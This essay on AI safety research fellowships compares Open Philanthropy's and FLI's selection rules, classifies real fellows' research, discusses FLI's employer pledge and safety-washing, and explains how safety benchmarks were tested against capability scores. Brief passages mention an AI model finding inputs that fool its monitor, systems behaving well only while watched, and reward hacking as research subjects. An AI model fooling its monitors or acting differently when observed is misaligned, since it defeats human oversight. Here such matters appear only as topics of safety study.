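Selectors can also ask every applicant to explain, step by step, how the project would make the world safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a list of such questions, covering how the researcher intends the work to reduce existential risk and how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities.

For example, a robustness student might write that companies will use one model to monitor another, and that the monitored model may find inputs that fool the monitor. She might then write that her method will make the monitor harder to fool and that companies will adopt it. A selector can then disagree with a particular step. If two selectors score the proposal differently, they can find out whether one of them doubts the science or the companies' willingness to use it. Later, the funder can compare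 the student's papers with the steps she said she would work on.

Turning such a path into a score is risky. If a selector gives each of the four steps an independent 70% chance, the whole argument gets only 24%. An applicant who honestly divides her reasoning into eight steps will look worse than one who writes two vague sentences, even if both arguments depend on the same assumptions. The format also suits subjects where somebody has already worked out a path that applicants can copy. The student questioning the concept of deception may have only the first step.

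In another online comment, Benson-Tilsen suggested a test that might be fairer to her. He thinks neglected ideas can offer philanthropists the biggest gains but are hard to evaluate and therefore easy for applicants to game. His quick solution was "proof of novel work", meaning that people who want money to work on a problem should first show they have done something about it that others haven't. An insightful essay could be enough. Novel work is harder to fake than concern about extinction. But the test favours students who had time for unpaid research, and it would exclude most of the newcomers a broad rule is supposed to attract.

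### Three applicants

Three invented applicants show how the wording and the procedure work together. Lena trains image classifiers to withstand hostile changes to their inputs. Tom develops tests of whether lending software treats some groups of borrowers unfairly. Ruth wants to know when training would produce a system that behaves well only while people are watching.

**Lena** has a fairly easy case to make to Open Philanthropy, which included defences against hostile inputs among its sample topics. It noted that such inputs reveal a mismatch between the concepts a system has learned and the ones people had in mind, and that this mismatch could cause other problems. Lena can start from this reason, but she has to show that she understands it and hasn't just copied it.

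Lena would need to give FLI an argument connecting her results to existential risk, and saying that classifiers should be reliable would not be enough. She could propose to attack and defend the models that monitor AI agents, with images as a first test case. If she does this work because the application made her think about it, the strict rule will have changed her research before FLI has spent anything. But the rule will have affected only her application if she proposes this work and then continues with images for five years.

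Tom has the hardest case to make under FLI's definition. His project is close to FLI's recidivism example, so he needs a coherent plan for generalising it. He might argue that "don't discriminate" and "don't deceive people" are both vague requirements that a regulator has to turn into tests, and propose to apply his methods for the first to the second. That could be a good thesis, but his advisor, an expert on consumer credit, must confirm support for a project that ends well outside that field.

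Tom could admit to Open Philanthropy that he hasn't yet worked out how far his methods will carry over. His chances would depend a lot on who reads his application. A reader who shares Critch's view that regulation needs technical groundwork might find his case compelling, but one with Christiano's priorities might see a capable student working on the wrong problem.

**Ruth** fits FLI's definition best, since deception is one of its examples, but the procedure is difficult for her. She can't write much of a specification because she doesn't know which mathematical framework to use, and the professor who knows most about the relevant mathematics has never thought about AI risk. A strict reader could reject her even though her question is the closest to the fellowship's purpose.

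Open Philanthropy would let a theorist say that she expected to spend a year choosing the right problem. But its outside readers were machine learning researchers, who might have preferred a project with experiments. The funder told applicants that the papers it cited weren't a literature review, and acknowledged that they probably over-represented deep learning (the use of large neural networks) and authors it had talked to. A theorist could still reasonably have wondered how her proposal would be received.

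### What fellows owe during the award

Open Philanthropy asked very little of fellows once it had chosen them. A statement of research interests was "not a binding commitment of any sort", and fellows could change topics within AI and machine learning. They could take internships anywhere, and the funder claimed no control over the intellectual property they produced. It would also try to support a fellow who wanted to leave academia and do research independently. Lena could switch to faster image generation in her third year without breaking any condition, and Ruth could do the same if she gave up on her theory.

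This freedom lets a fellow abandon a bad idea without pretending that it is going well. It also means that the selectors had to rely on their judgment of her motives for years. Students who joined in the fifth year of their PhD were an exception, because Open Philanthropy supported them one year at a time and could reconsider sooner.

Under the terms quoted in the discussion of *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, FLI's fellows must show that they are still eligible by submitting a progress report of about one page by July 1 each year. FLI also expects them to attend annual workshops. If Lena switched to image generation, she would have to explain how it served existential safety or lose the award. Benson-Tilsen found the report reasonable but wanted FLI to say more clearly what it did and didn't expect. Ruth would want to know whether trying two frameworks that both failed counts as progress.

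Fellows can write the yearly page in an afternoon. Like the statement, it is the student's own description of her work, but the funder can compare it with her papers and with what she wrote the year before. A student who meant to relabel her research as safety work would have to keep doing so for five years. The workshops may be a better check, because it is harder to bluff in conversation with people who work on the subject.

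### The pledge about employers

FLI also limits how much pay fellows can keep from certain jobs after the fellowship. The terms of its latest round cover companies that are racing to build AI at least as capable as people and aren't pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Fellows must confirm they know that FLI considers it a net negative for humanity when a fellow goes to work for such a company, "even on a safety team". They also agree that if they take a job at one within two years of finishing, they will donate half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity acceptable to both them and FLI.

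She doesn't have to agree with FLI's assessment, but she does have to know about it and accept the consequence, which is large. On a salary of $300,000, she would give away $150,000 a year. At a 30% tax rate, she would keep $105,000 instead of $210,000 if she could deduct the whole donation, and $60,000 if she could deduct none of it. The wording sets no end date for the donations, so someone who joins a company after 23 months could owe half her pay for as long as she stays, while someone who joins after 25 months owes nothing.

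The pledge adds a strict rule about employers to the strict rule about research topics. Ruth would owe half her pay if she joined Anthropic to continue her work on deception, but nothing if she joined a bank and stopped working on AI risk.

FLI says it set this condition because it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. A student who hopes for a well-paid job at a company may hesitate to publish a thesis showing that its safety tests don't work, or may choose gentler topics without noticing. If she knows she would have to give away half the salary, the job has less influence on her during the doctorate. FLI also understandably objects to spending around five years' support on training staff for companies it believes are endangering everyone.

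People also disagree about whether safety researchers do any good inside these companies. In a LessWrong exchange about OpenAI, in the comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, one commenter argued that safety-minded people in junior posts have almost no power to change anything, could do more elsewhere, and let the company point to them as evidence that it takes safety seriously. The commenter was replying to someone who thought the case for any one such person joining OpenAI grew stronger as fewer of them wanted to work there. Both were giving opinions, but a funder who accepts the first argument has a reason for the pledge that doesn't depend on conflicts of interest.

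The case against the pledge is that these companies have work for safety researchers. The report's interviewees at the large AI companies described a long backlog of safety experiments and wanted experienced people to run them. If those experiments reduce the risk, discouraging FLI's fellows from joining the companies increases it. The pledge also treats someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a model before its release the same as someone who makes the model more powerful.

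The pledge may also affect who applies. A strong student with another funding offer could accept that instead and keep her options open, so FLI might end up with fellows who never intended to work for these companies. The pledge would then change few careers and deter some good applicants. FLI might reply that it wants students who find the condition easy to accept, since giving up a possible salary is better evidence of concern than a paragraph in a statement. But the pledge would also exclude a student who cares just as much about the risk and believes she could reduce it most from inside a company.

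## Who was funded under each rule

Lena, Tom and Ruth are invented, but both funders published short descriptions of the real students they chose. Applying FLI's definition to Open Philanthropy's descriptions gives a rough idea of how many of its fellows a strict rule would have admitted. Very few of the 15 fellows from 2018 and 2019 clearly qualify on the descriptions alone, but most of the 11 from 2022 do.

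The comparison uses three labels. Research is *inside on its face* if the funder describes it as getting AI systems to act on people's values or preferences, or as keeping systems safe while they become more capable. It is *inside only with a plan* if it concerns robustness, fairness, interpretability or safe operation, with no stated connection to catastrophe. It is *outside on its face* if it mainly aims to make AI more capable or to understand learning in general. A student whose research was outside on its face could still have qualified under FLI's definition, but would have had to explain more than students with the other labels.

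Some descriptions could reasonably get a different label, so the tables also show where a demanding reader and a generous reader would disagree with the main label. The demanding reader counts alignment research as inside only if the description also mentions increasingly capable or generally intelligent systems. The generous reader counts interpretability and mathematical guarantees about a system's behaviour as inside whatever their purpose, because FLI gives interpretability and verification as examples. This reader also moves general research into the middle group if the description mentions objectives, risks or robustness.

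### The classes of 2018 and 2019

| Fellow | Class | Research as described | Main label | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Provably reliable and fair systems, especially against adversaries | With a plan | Inside (generous) |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Tools for inference and optimisation in large models | Outside | |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings, with theoretical guarantees | With a plan | Inside (generous) |
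| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | How people learn language, to set better objectives for language systems | Outside | With a plan (generous) |
| Michael Janner | 2018 | Reproducing people's flexible problem-solving in machines | Outside | |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Strategic reasoning in games with hidden information | Outside | |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Explaining and improving what neural networks represent internally | With a plan | Inside (generous) |
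| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Scaling networks towards trillions of parameters; also the risks of applications | Outside | With a plan (generous) |
| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | Robust and reliable systems, and the principles behind modern methods | With a plan | |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | Provable methods for robustness, privacy and fairness | With a plan | Inside (generous) |
| Lydia T. Liu | 2019 | Reliable algorithms with guarantees and good long-term social effects | With a plan | Inside (generous) |
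| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | Learning when the system chooses its data or the environment reacts | Outside | |
| Pratyusha Kalluri | 2019 | Conceptual reasoning inside models, including interpretability | With a plan | Inside (generous) |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2019 | Language-using agents that collaborate with people and act safely | With a plan | |
| Smitha Milli | 2019 | Value-aligned systems that cope with the complexities of human behaviour | Inside | With a plan (demanding) |

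On the main labels, one of the 15 fellows is inside FLI's rule, eight need a plan and six are outside. The rule would have admitted only Milli if none of the eight had produced a convincing plan, and nine fellows if all eight had.

Even Milli's case is open to dispute. Open Philanthropy said she was studying how a system can learn what users prefer when they behave irrationally, and how it can make the right decisions when people adapt to it strategically. A powerful AI system would face both problems, but so does a bank whose customers learn what raises their credit scores. A demanding reader would want to know which kind of system she had in mind.

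Gomez is probably the clearest contrast with FLI's definition. Adding many more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, is a standard way to make a system more capable. Open Philanthropy also mentioned his "humanist stance" on machine learning applications and their risks, so a generous reader might invite him to submit a plan.

The six fellows outside FLI's definition don't fit easily under Open Philanthropy's later topic headings either, which suggests that the early selectors didn't choose mainly by topic. That agrees with what Catherine, the employee who answered the 2019 scholarship proposal, said about the fellows.

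A description of a few sentences is much weaker evidence than an application. Brown might have given the selectors an excellent argument that strategic reasoning between AI systems matters for catastrophic risk, but the public description of his poker research wouldn't show it. The labels therefore measure how the funder presented its fellows' research, which may differ from what the selectors knew about it.

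### The class of 2022

| Fellow | Research as described | Main label | Another reading | Also an FLI fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | Robustness of learning agents and ways to check the rewards they learn | Inside | With a plan (demanding) | |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | Scalable, robust methods for aligning AI with human values | Inside | With a plan (demanding) | |
| Cynthia Chen | Systems aligned with human preferences when mistakes are costly | Inside | With a plan (demanding) | Yes |
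| Daniel Kunin | Physics-based theory of how neural networks learn | Outside | With a plan (generous) | |
| Erik Jenner | Alignment methods that could scale to arbitrarily powerful systems | Inside | | Yes |
| Johannes Treutlein | Keeping systems safe and reliable as their capabilities increase | Inside | | Yes |
| Lauro Langosco | Getting generally intelligent systems to do what their operator wants | Inside | | |
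| Maksym Andriushchenko | Robustness to hostile inputs, and a standard benchmark for it | With a plan | | |
| Qian Huang | Making machine reasoning more like human reasoning | With a plan | Inside (generous) | |
| Usman Anwar | Human-aligned systems that learn from people and from each other | Inside | With a plan (demanding) | Yes |
| Zhijing Jin | More robust and explainable language models, aligned with human values | Inside | With a plan (demanding) | Yes |

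Counting keywords would be a poor substitute for reading the descriptions. Open Philanthropy described Huang as interested in "aligning" machine reasoning with human reasoning, but a machine can reason exactly as people do and still pursue something nobody wants. Gleave's description doesn't contain the word, although much of his research concerned whether a system had learned the right reward. He had also shown that one agent can make another fail by behaving seemingly at random, and was investigating whether agents with superhuman skill at a narrow task had the same weakness.

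| Reader | 2018 and 2019 (15 fellows) | 2022 (11 fellows) |
|---|---|---|
| Main labels | 1 inside, 8 with a plan, 6 outside | 8 inside, 2 with a plan, 1 outside |
| Demanding | 0 inside, 9 with a plan, 6 outside | 3 inside, 7 with a plan, 1 outside |
| Generous | 7 inside, 4 with a plan, 4 outside | 9 inside, 2 with a plan, none outside |

The 2022 class is closer to alignment than the early classes whichever reader labels the fellows, but the size of the difference is much less certain. A generous reader counts 47% of the early fellows as within the definition, more than the 27% a demanding reader counts in 2022, so the choice of reader can matter as much as the year. The classes are also small, and changing one label in 2022 moves that year's share by nine percentage points.

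Most of the change seems to have come after 2020. Only two of the ten fellows Open Philanthropy described that year count as inside under the main labels. Dan Hendrycks was working on measuring a model's alignment with human values, and Leqi Liu wanted systems to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Four others need a plan, and the remaining four are outside.

This timing fits the stricter wording that Open Philanthropy adopted in 2021 or later, but the staff involved also changed, and different readers can choose different students under the same rule. Daniel Dewey investigated the grants for the first two classes and shared the job with Catherine Olsson in 2020. Beckstead and Bergal were the staff readers later.

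The applicants probably changed as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of applicants worked on alignment in 2018 and 60% did in 2022. Even if selectors ignored topic, the share of fellows working on alignment would have risen about sixfold. Nobody outside the funder has seen the rejected applications, so outsiders can't tell from the lists of winners how much of the change came from the selectors' preferences and how much from who applied.

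A change in vocabulary may also explain some of the difference. Open Philanthropy used some form of the word "align" in describing one of the 15 early fellows and seven of the 11 in 2022. A student's research on learning people's preferences in 2018 could have been called alignment research four years later.

### The five fellows both funders chose

Chen, Jenner, Treutlein, Anwar and Jin held both awards, and all five count as inside under the main labels. They were five of Open Philanthropy's 11 fellows that year and five of the eight in FLI's first class. This much overlap would be very surprising if the two rules had led to completely different kinds of student.

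The overlap of five fellows would be stronger evidence if each funder had chosen them without knowing the other's decision. Neither funder's published list explains how the overlap arose, but the two organisations shared the cost, so they must have talked at some point. The shared fellows also explain only part of the move towards alignment. Of Open Philanthropy's other six fellows, three fall inside the strict definition on the main labels, compared with one of 15 in the early classes.

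Open Philanthropy's announcement almost certainly mislabels the five as "Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows". It also describes each of them as a current or incoming doctoral student, and the Future of Life Institute lists them under its PhD fellowships. Jin's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, likewise recorded hers as a PhD fellowship in *Zhijing Jin, Future of Life Institute, Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship* (2022). According to the Future of Life Institute, the postdoctoral award is a separate programme with an $80,000 stipend, twice the doctoral one.

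Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $1,840,000 on the 2022 class, or roughly $167,000 a fellow, compared with $290,000 in 2019. Sharing the cost of some fellows helps explain the difference. Counting each shared fellow as half raises the 2022 figure to about $216,000. Part of the remaining gap may be that Gleave was already in his fifth year and needed much less than five years of support.

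The counterfactual effect of a shared award is hard to assign to either funder. If FLI had turned Jenner down, Open Philanthropy might have paid for all of his doctorate, and he would probably have done much the same research. In that case, FLI's half mainly let Open Philanthropy spend money on someone else. Both funders can list Jenner as a success, but anyone adding up their effects would have to count him only once.

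The Future of Life Institute's profiles of the shared fellows also show how much a label can depend on which sentence one reads. *Erik Jenner* summarises his research as principled techniques for aligning even very powerful systems, which easily fits the definition. *Xin Cynthia Chen* gives only "safe reinforcement learning", which would need a plan to qualify. The summary in *Usman Anwar* includes impact regularizers, which are penalties that discourage a system from causing large side effects.

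Jin's case is the most striking. Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin* summarizes her doctoral research in one line as promoting natural language processing (the use of computers to handle human language) for social good and connecting it with the study of cause and effect. A reader who saw only that line would probably not count her work as safety research. The longer biography below it, which matches Open Philanthropy's, presents robustness and explainability as part of "inner alignment" and agreement with human values as part of "outer alignment". Roughly, outer alignment means giving a system the right objective, and inner alignment means making sure the system learns it. Those two phrases make the same research look much closer to the fellowship's purpose.

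### How narrow the strict programme was

Of FLI's 15 doctoral fellows, eight were in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. They include Stephen Casper, who wrote the reply to Christiano's essay.

Several of the fellows whom only the Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded worked in borderline fields. Erik Jones gives his subject as the robustness of forthcoming machine learning systems. His project at the time was on robustness problems in structured prediction, where a system produces an output with several connected parts, such as a sentence. FLI also described him as wanting future systems to be aligned with human preferences, so he counts as a safety researcher under the main labels. Without that description, his case would be much like that of Andrew Ilyas, who needs a plan to count.

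Alexander Pan's research combined alignment with robustness and anomaly detection (noticing when something unusual is happening), according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Alexander Pan*. Kayo Yin studied the internal mechanisms of large language models and also developed language models for signed languages, according to FLI's *Kayo Yin*. Yin's work on internal mechanisms could help people predict what a model will do in a new situation, while the work on signed languages is valuable to deaf people but has no obvious connection to extinction. FLI funds a student for five years, and few students work on only one topic for that long.

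None of these three descriptions resembles Gomez's research on scaling or Brown's on poker. In practice, FLI's rule seems to have allowed plenty of research on robustness and interpretability, at least when students could relate it to alignment. The rule probably did more to exclude general capabilities research.

The 15 papers that FLI lists as results cover an even wider range. The table groups them by subject and shows how many came from the Jinesis AI Lab, which Jin leads at the University of Toronto.

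| Subject | Papers | From Jin's laboratory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment in general | 2 | 0 | Open problems in learning from human feedback |
| Attacks on language models and defences against them | 5 | 3 | How further training can weaken a model's safeguards |
| How models work internally | 2 | 2 | How a model handles facts and counterfactuals |
| Cooperation between AI agents | 2 | 2 | Whether reasoning models become free-riders |
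| Moral and political judgment | 4 | 4 | Political bias in language models |

The papers in the first row are very close to FLI's definition. The paper on learning from human feedback, by Casper, Chen, Anwar and others, examines the limits of training a system on people's judgments of its outputs. The other paper, to which Yawen Duan contributed, is a survey of alignment. Nearly everyone who wants to fund existential safety would accept both subjects.

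The papers in the last row are harder to reconcile with the definition. One uses language processing to study how content moderation differs between countries. Removing the wrong posts can harm people, but the harm isn't existential, so the paper would need a plan. Another tests whether language models lean towards democratic or authoritarian views.

In her profile, Jin presents the second paper as research on how AI might enable authoritarianism, which supplies part of an argument for it. FLI's idea of an existential catastrophe isn't limited to extinction, so a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever could qualify even if nobody died. A selector could reasonably doubt the several steps from a chatbot's opinion of a political leader to a permanent dictatorship. But the subject isn't absurd under FLI's wording, and a similar argument about censorship might cover content moderation.

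The list is a poor sample of the research that FLI's 15 doctoral fellowships supported. Jin's laboratory accounts for 11 of the 15 papers, and most of those date from 2024 or 2025, after the class of 2022 had started. Some may be by her students and collaborators with other funding. Ten of the 15 fellows have no paper on the list under their own names, although at least some of them published relevant research. Pan, for example, lists a paper on what happens when designers specify a reward badly, and another on the trade-off between rewards and ethical behaviour. Both are closer to FLI's central concern than the content moderation paper is.

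A student deciding whether to apply to an existential safety fellowship may see her own topic, political bias, listed among its results and reasonably conclude that her work is eligible. Even if FLI keeps the same definition for years, applicants who see such examples can gradually come to think it funds a broader range of work.

### What some fellows did later

Several fellows who went on to work in AI safety were already doing so before their awards. Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) announced Gleave as a new fund manager and described him as a Berkeley doctoral candidate working on technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy chose him for its fellowship a year and a half later, so the award can't have introduced him to the subject, though it may have helped him finish his doctorate. He finished in 2022 and co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit that works on trustworthy AI, and became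 its chief executive, according to the biographies on Manifund, a charitable funding site.

Manifund lists Hendrycks, a 2020 fellow, as executive director of the Center for AI Safety. When he won the fellowship, Open Philanthropy already described his research as working out the components needed for safe AI. His career is good evidence that the broad programme could pick people who later became influential in safety. It is much weaker evidence that a broad rule turns newcomers into safety researchers, because he would probably have qualified under FLI's definition too.

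Langosco and Pan, both 2022 fellows, must have started on their subjects before the fellowships could have paid for much of the research. Langosco's paper on *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, appeared at a major conference the year he won his award, according to CIFAR's profile of his supervisor, *David Krueger*. Pan's paper on badly specified rewards also appeared in 2022, when he was still an incoming doctoral student.

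Anwar continued to work in the field he had described. In a 2024 paper, he and three colleagues found that combining several reward models can reduce *overoptimization*, which is closely related to reward hacking. He also helped write an agenda of more than 200 research questions about language models. In 2024 he was a mentor for another research fellowship, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*. Both funders hoped for this sort of influence on younger researchers, though either award alone might have been enough.

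These careers can't show how often fellows moved into safety or into capabilities research, because people who lead safety organisations or mention a safety award on their websites are easier to find than the rest. A fair count would have to follow every fellow. Some early fellows were already in capabilities research and may never have left it. Gomez was scaling up neural networks when he won his award, and Open Philanthropy noted that Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind and a founding member of its AlphaGo project, which built a program to play the board game Go. If they stayed in capabilities research, the fellowship failed to redirect them, but it didn't lead them there either.

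Jin's public description of her work changed more than any of these. The summary of her doctoral research emphasised social good and causality. FLI's profile now quotes her citing "potentially catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI misalignment" as a reason for working on safety, and lists research on tampering, model internals and cooperation between agents. Schmidt Sciences' *Zhijing Jin* shows that her later funding also comes from a safety programme, AI Safety Science.

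The fellowships may have contributed to this change, but the whole field was also changing, and language models had become far more capable since 2022. Jin also still works on causal reasoning and AI for science, so safety is only part of her laboratory's work. As a professor, she can introduce many more students to safety research than she could as a fellow. Some of them will probably work on political bias or content moderation, and a later funder will have to decide whether that counts as safety research.

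## Dilution and safety-washing

Suppose a student on a safety fellowship publishes a test for political bias in language models. A critic might suspect her of relabelling, or calling the work safety research only to win the award. Someone who believes she was sincere might still worry about dilution, where papers like hers make research on catastrophe harder to find. A company might also use her test for safety-washing, by reporting a good score as evidence that its new model is safer when the model has only become more competent. These complaints often come up together, but one can be justified without the others.

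| | Who gains | Whom it misleads | How a broad rule could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Applicants, and professors whose groups get the money | Selectors | A loose test of relevance is easy to meet with a few well-chosen sentences |
| Dilution | Newcomers who share the label's jobs and funding | Employers, donors and officials who use the label to find experts on catastrophe | The fund pays for other research and calls the students safety fellows |
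| Safety-washing | Developers who want their models to look safer | Customers, regulators and the public | The fund pays for tests and methods that mostly reflect general competence |

### Relabelling

A broad rule may produce less relabelling than a strict one. In 2020 Open Philanthropy's fellowship was open to any topic within AI, so a student of image generation could describe her research accurately and exaggerate only her motives. Under FLI's definition she has a strong reason to invent a link to catastrophe. The temptation is greatest for applicants whose work falls just outside the definition, because one persuasive paragraph could win them five years of funding. A funder could reduce relabelling by broadening its rule, but it would then openly fund research that has little to do with catastrophe.

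Most of the evidence on how researchers adapt to funders comes from other subjects. University of Warwick's *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (2006) describes a paper by Jane Calvert, who found that scientists can change what they mean by "basic research" mid-sentence. According to the article, academics will claim industrial relevance if a funder favours it, but call the same work pure research when a business asks for something useful. Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a blog post, considers what would happen if the money for nanotechnology ran out. The blogger's first reaction, at a seminar, was that nothing would change because scientists would just relabel their work again. This was a quick opinion, but it shows how ordinary relabelling can seem to people in a fashionable field.

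Interview studies suggest that researchers often change the research itself to win funding, not just how they describe it. In *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) compared experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, who had come to depend more on outside grants as budgets shrank. Their strategies differed by country, and between top scientists and the rest. Adapting to funders affected the content, quality and innovativeness of their research. In a companion article, *The 'Quality Myth'* (2006), Laudel used interviews with 45 German and 21 Australian physicists to test the assumption that good quality is enough to win a grant. If it isn't, even an excellent student may have to adjust her topic to get funded.

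Laudel thinks the findings apply to other fields that need expensive resources and have moved from steady university money to outside grants. Machine learning partly fits this description. A student who trains large models needs a lot of computing power, but a theorist like Ruth can do much of her work on a whiteboard and has less reason to adapt once she has a stipend.

*How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* (O'Kane, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with more than 40 scientists who had won health research grants in New Zealand. Addressing a funder's criteria well improved their chances and could make the research more valuable, but scientists could also overdo it, with undesirable side effects. An applicant to a safety fellowship, for example, might add a chapter about regulating chatbots to please a selector and then spend a year on a subject she doesn't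 understand, which would leave both her and the funder worse off.

In *The Mundane Politics of 'Security Research'*, Möllers followed a German group that developed a government-funded "smart" video surveillance system. The researchers had to satisfy the government's commission while pursuing their own research and careers, and they tailored their research problems to manage the conflicts. A safety fellow whose advisor wants conference papers could face a similar conflict. A study of one group can't show how common this is, and the effect seems to vary from person to person. In *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, biomedical scientists described considerable pressure to adapt as funding concentrated on fewer specialties, but they differed widely in how much they thought it affected their own choice of problems.

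Researchers can also study adaptation by looking at what scientists publish after their grants end. The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* describes a study of targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland, which compared lead researchers' publications before, during and after the grants with those of researchers on ordinary grants. According to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*, the institute concluded that targeted calls don't shift what scientists study in the longer term. This fits the fading that Myers found after targeted medical grants. Neither result shows whether the winners had relabelled their work or changed it temporarily.

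A safety funder could try to separate those possibilities for its own fellows. It could use the design of *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, which compares grant winners with rejected applicants and with similar researchers who never applied, and measures how close each one's topics are to the funder's calls. But if the measure relied on the wording of abstracts, a student who had only learned to write "alignment" would appear to have moved toward safety research. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a conference abstract covering more than 10,000 targeted grants, sorts papers into topics by which papers cite which. Citations are harder to manipulate than wording, though a student could still add some to make a paper look like safety research.

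There is much less direct evidence from AI safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety benchmarks, lists the framing of grant applications as one cause of safetywashing but gives no cases or counts. Nobody seems to have compared safety fellows' proposals with the papers they later wrote.

### Dilution

Dilution can happen even if every applicant is honest. In a hypothetical field of 100 papers, 60 are aimed at catastrophic risk. A funder with a broad definition of safety research then supports another 100 papers, 20 of them with that aim. The share of papers aimed at catastrophic risk falls from 60% to 40%, even though their number rises from 60 to 80.

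A researcher who already knows whose work to read loses nothing and has 20 more papers to learn from. People who rely on the "safety research" label are worse off. The next table shows what happens if they choose at random among papers with that label, or among their authors, assuming one author per paper.

| | 100 papers, 60 on catastrophic risk | 200 papers, 80 on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
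| Papers to read to find ten on catastrophic risk | About 17 | 25 |
| Chance that at least one of two reviewers works on catastrophic risk | 84% | 64% |
| Grants for catastrophic risk out of every ten | 6 | 4 |

If the total stays at ten grants, researchers on catastrophic risk get four instead of six. If the larger field attracts more money and the total rises to 15, they still get six, and any further growth leaves them better off. Defenders of a broad rule hope for such growth, since a bigger and more respectable field may appeal to universities and governments that would never fund research on extinction alone.

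Nobody really chooses at random, and a specialist grantmaker can read the papers. But a university committee hiring its first professor of AI safety may not be able to tell the difference, and neither may an official who needs an adviser on short notice. *What Is AI Safety?* points out that a discipline's boundaries influence which researchers people treat as experts and include in political discussions, especially when funders, journals and departments adopt those boundaries. This is also a problem for strict rules, because if "AI safety" came to mean only work on extinction risk, an official writing rules for lending software might never hear from someone like Tom.

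A clear name such as FLI's "existential safety" prevents some of the harm. The worst case is a broad fund with a narrow-sounding name, because people will trust that it selected fellows by a strict definition when it didn't. The benefit also depends on whether researchers would have written the 20 extra papers anyway.

Real numbers would improve the example, but there doesn't seem to be a public count of safety papers from 2025 or 2026 that separates out work on catastrophic risk. The closest is probably Roytburg and Miller's survey of conference papers from 2020 to 2025. About 2,900 of those papers matched safety keywords but not ethics ones, though a safety keyword isn't enough to tell whether the author had catastrophic risk in mind.

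Even a careful count would be controversial. One online critic of Open Philanthropy's technical grants complains that the money goes to alignment methods that won't work on superintelligent systems. The critic thinks these methods get funded because academics can make visible progress on them and funders can easily assess it, which leaves theory badly underfunded. The critic also thinks other donors wrongly assume someone is taking care of technical research. This complaint concerns dilution within a programme devoted to catastrophic risk, and the critic might count far fewer of the 60 original papers as safety research.

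Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would question how much there was to dilute, since they argue that the field was never concentrated on extinction risk. The smaller community that formed around extinction risk can still find its own label less useful than before.

### Where the term safety-washing came from

In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the term for misleadingly presenting oneself or one's projects as helpful to alignment. He modelled it on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how good it is for the environment. One of his examples was an oil company that reportedly spent little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. Scholl thought some safetywashing was already happening and expected it to get worse as alignment attracted more money and attention.

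Scholl's example from AI was a company that planned to train models to use every API (an interface through which one program controls another) and presented this as the safest route to general intelligence. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but he knew about it only from the company's website. He also noted that greenwashing can have benefits. A hotel sign asking guests to reuse towels probably saves some water, even if the manager mainly wants a smaller bill.

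Scholl may have popularised the term without being the first to use it. A commenter on his post remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018, when the people using it were presumably thinking of harms AI was already causing.

*Beware safety washing*, a later online post, stretches the term further to include people who talk about "safety" when they mean that an AI system is unbiased or not hateful. On that definition, a broad funder could be guilty of safety-washing just by supporting fairness research. A reader objected that outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, and that making systems harmless now seems relevant to keeping them harmless later. The objection is fair. A funder who believes Critch's case for fairness may be mistaken but isn't deceiving anyone.

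Ren and colleagues ask only whether a technique that people call safety research improves safety disproportionately, not what its developers intended. Besides grant applications, they name two causes of safety-washing: companies want good publicity, and people tend to accept anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research. A fellowship could strengthen this second tendency, since a paper on faster training may look like safety work if its author holds an existential safety award.

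### How Ren and colleagues tested safety benchmarks

Two of Ren's co-authors, Hendrycks and Pan, are among the fellows of the two programmes. Ren's team wanted to know whether models score well on safety benchmarks mainly because they are more capable generally.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had an average of zero and the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, then:

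capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next they scored each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. Spearman correlation compares rankings. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. The differences in rank are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15), which is 0.8, or 80%. If one ranking were the reverse of the other, it would be −100%.

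The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities at about that level adds little information. Ren and colleagues called any correlation under 40% low. A negative correlation means more capable models did worse on safety, so a developer couldn't improve the score just by training a bigger model.

| Area | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
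|---|---|---|
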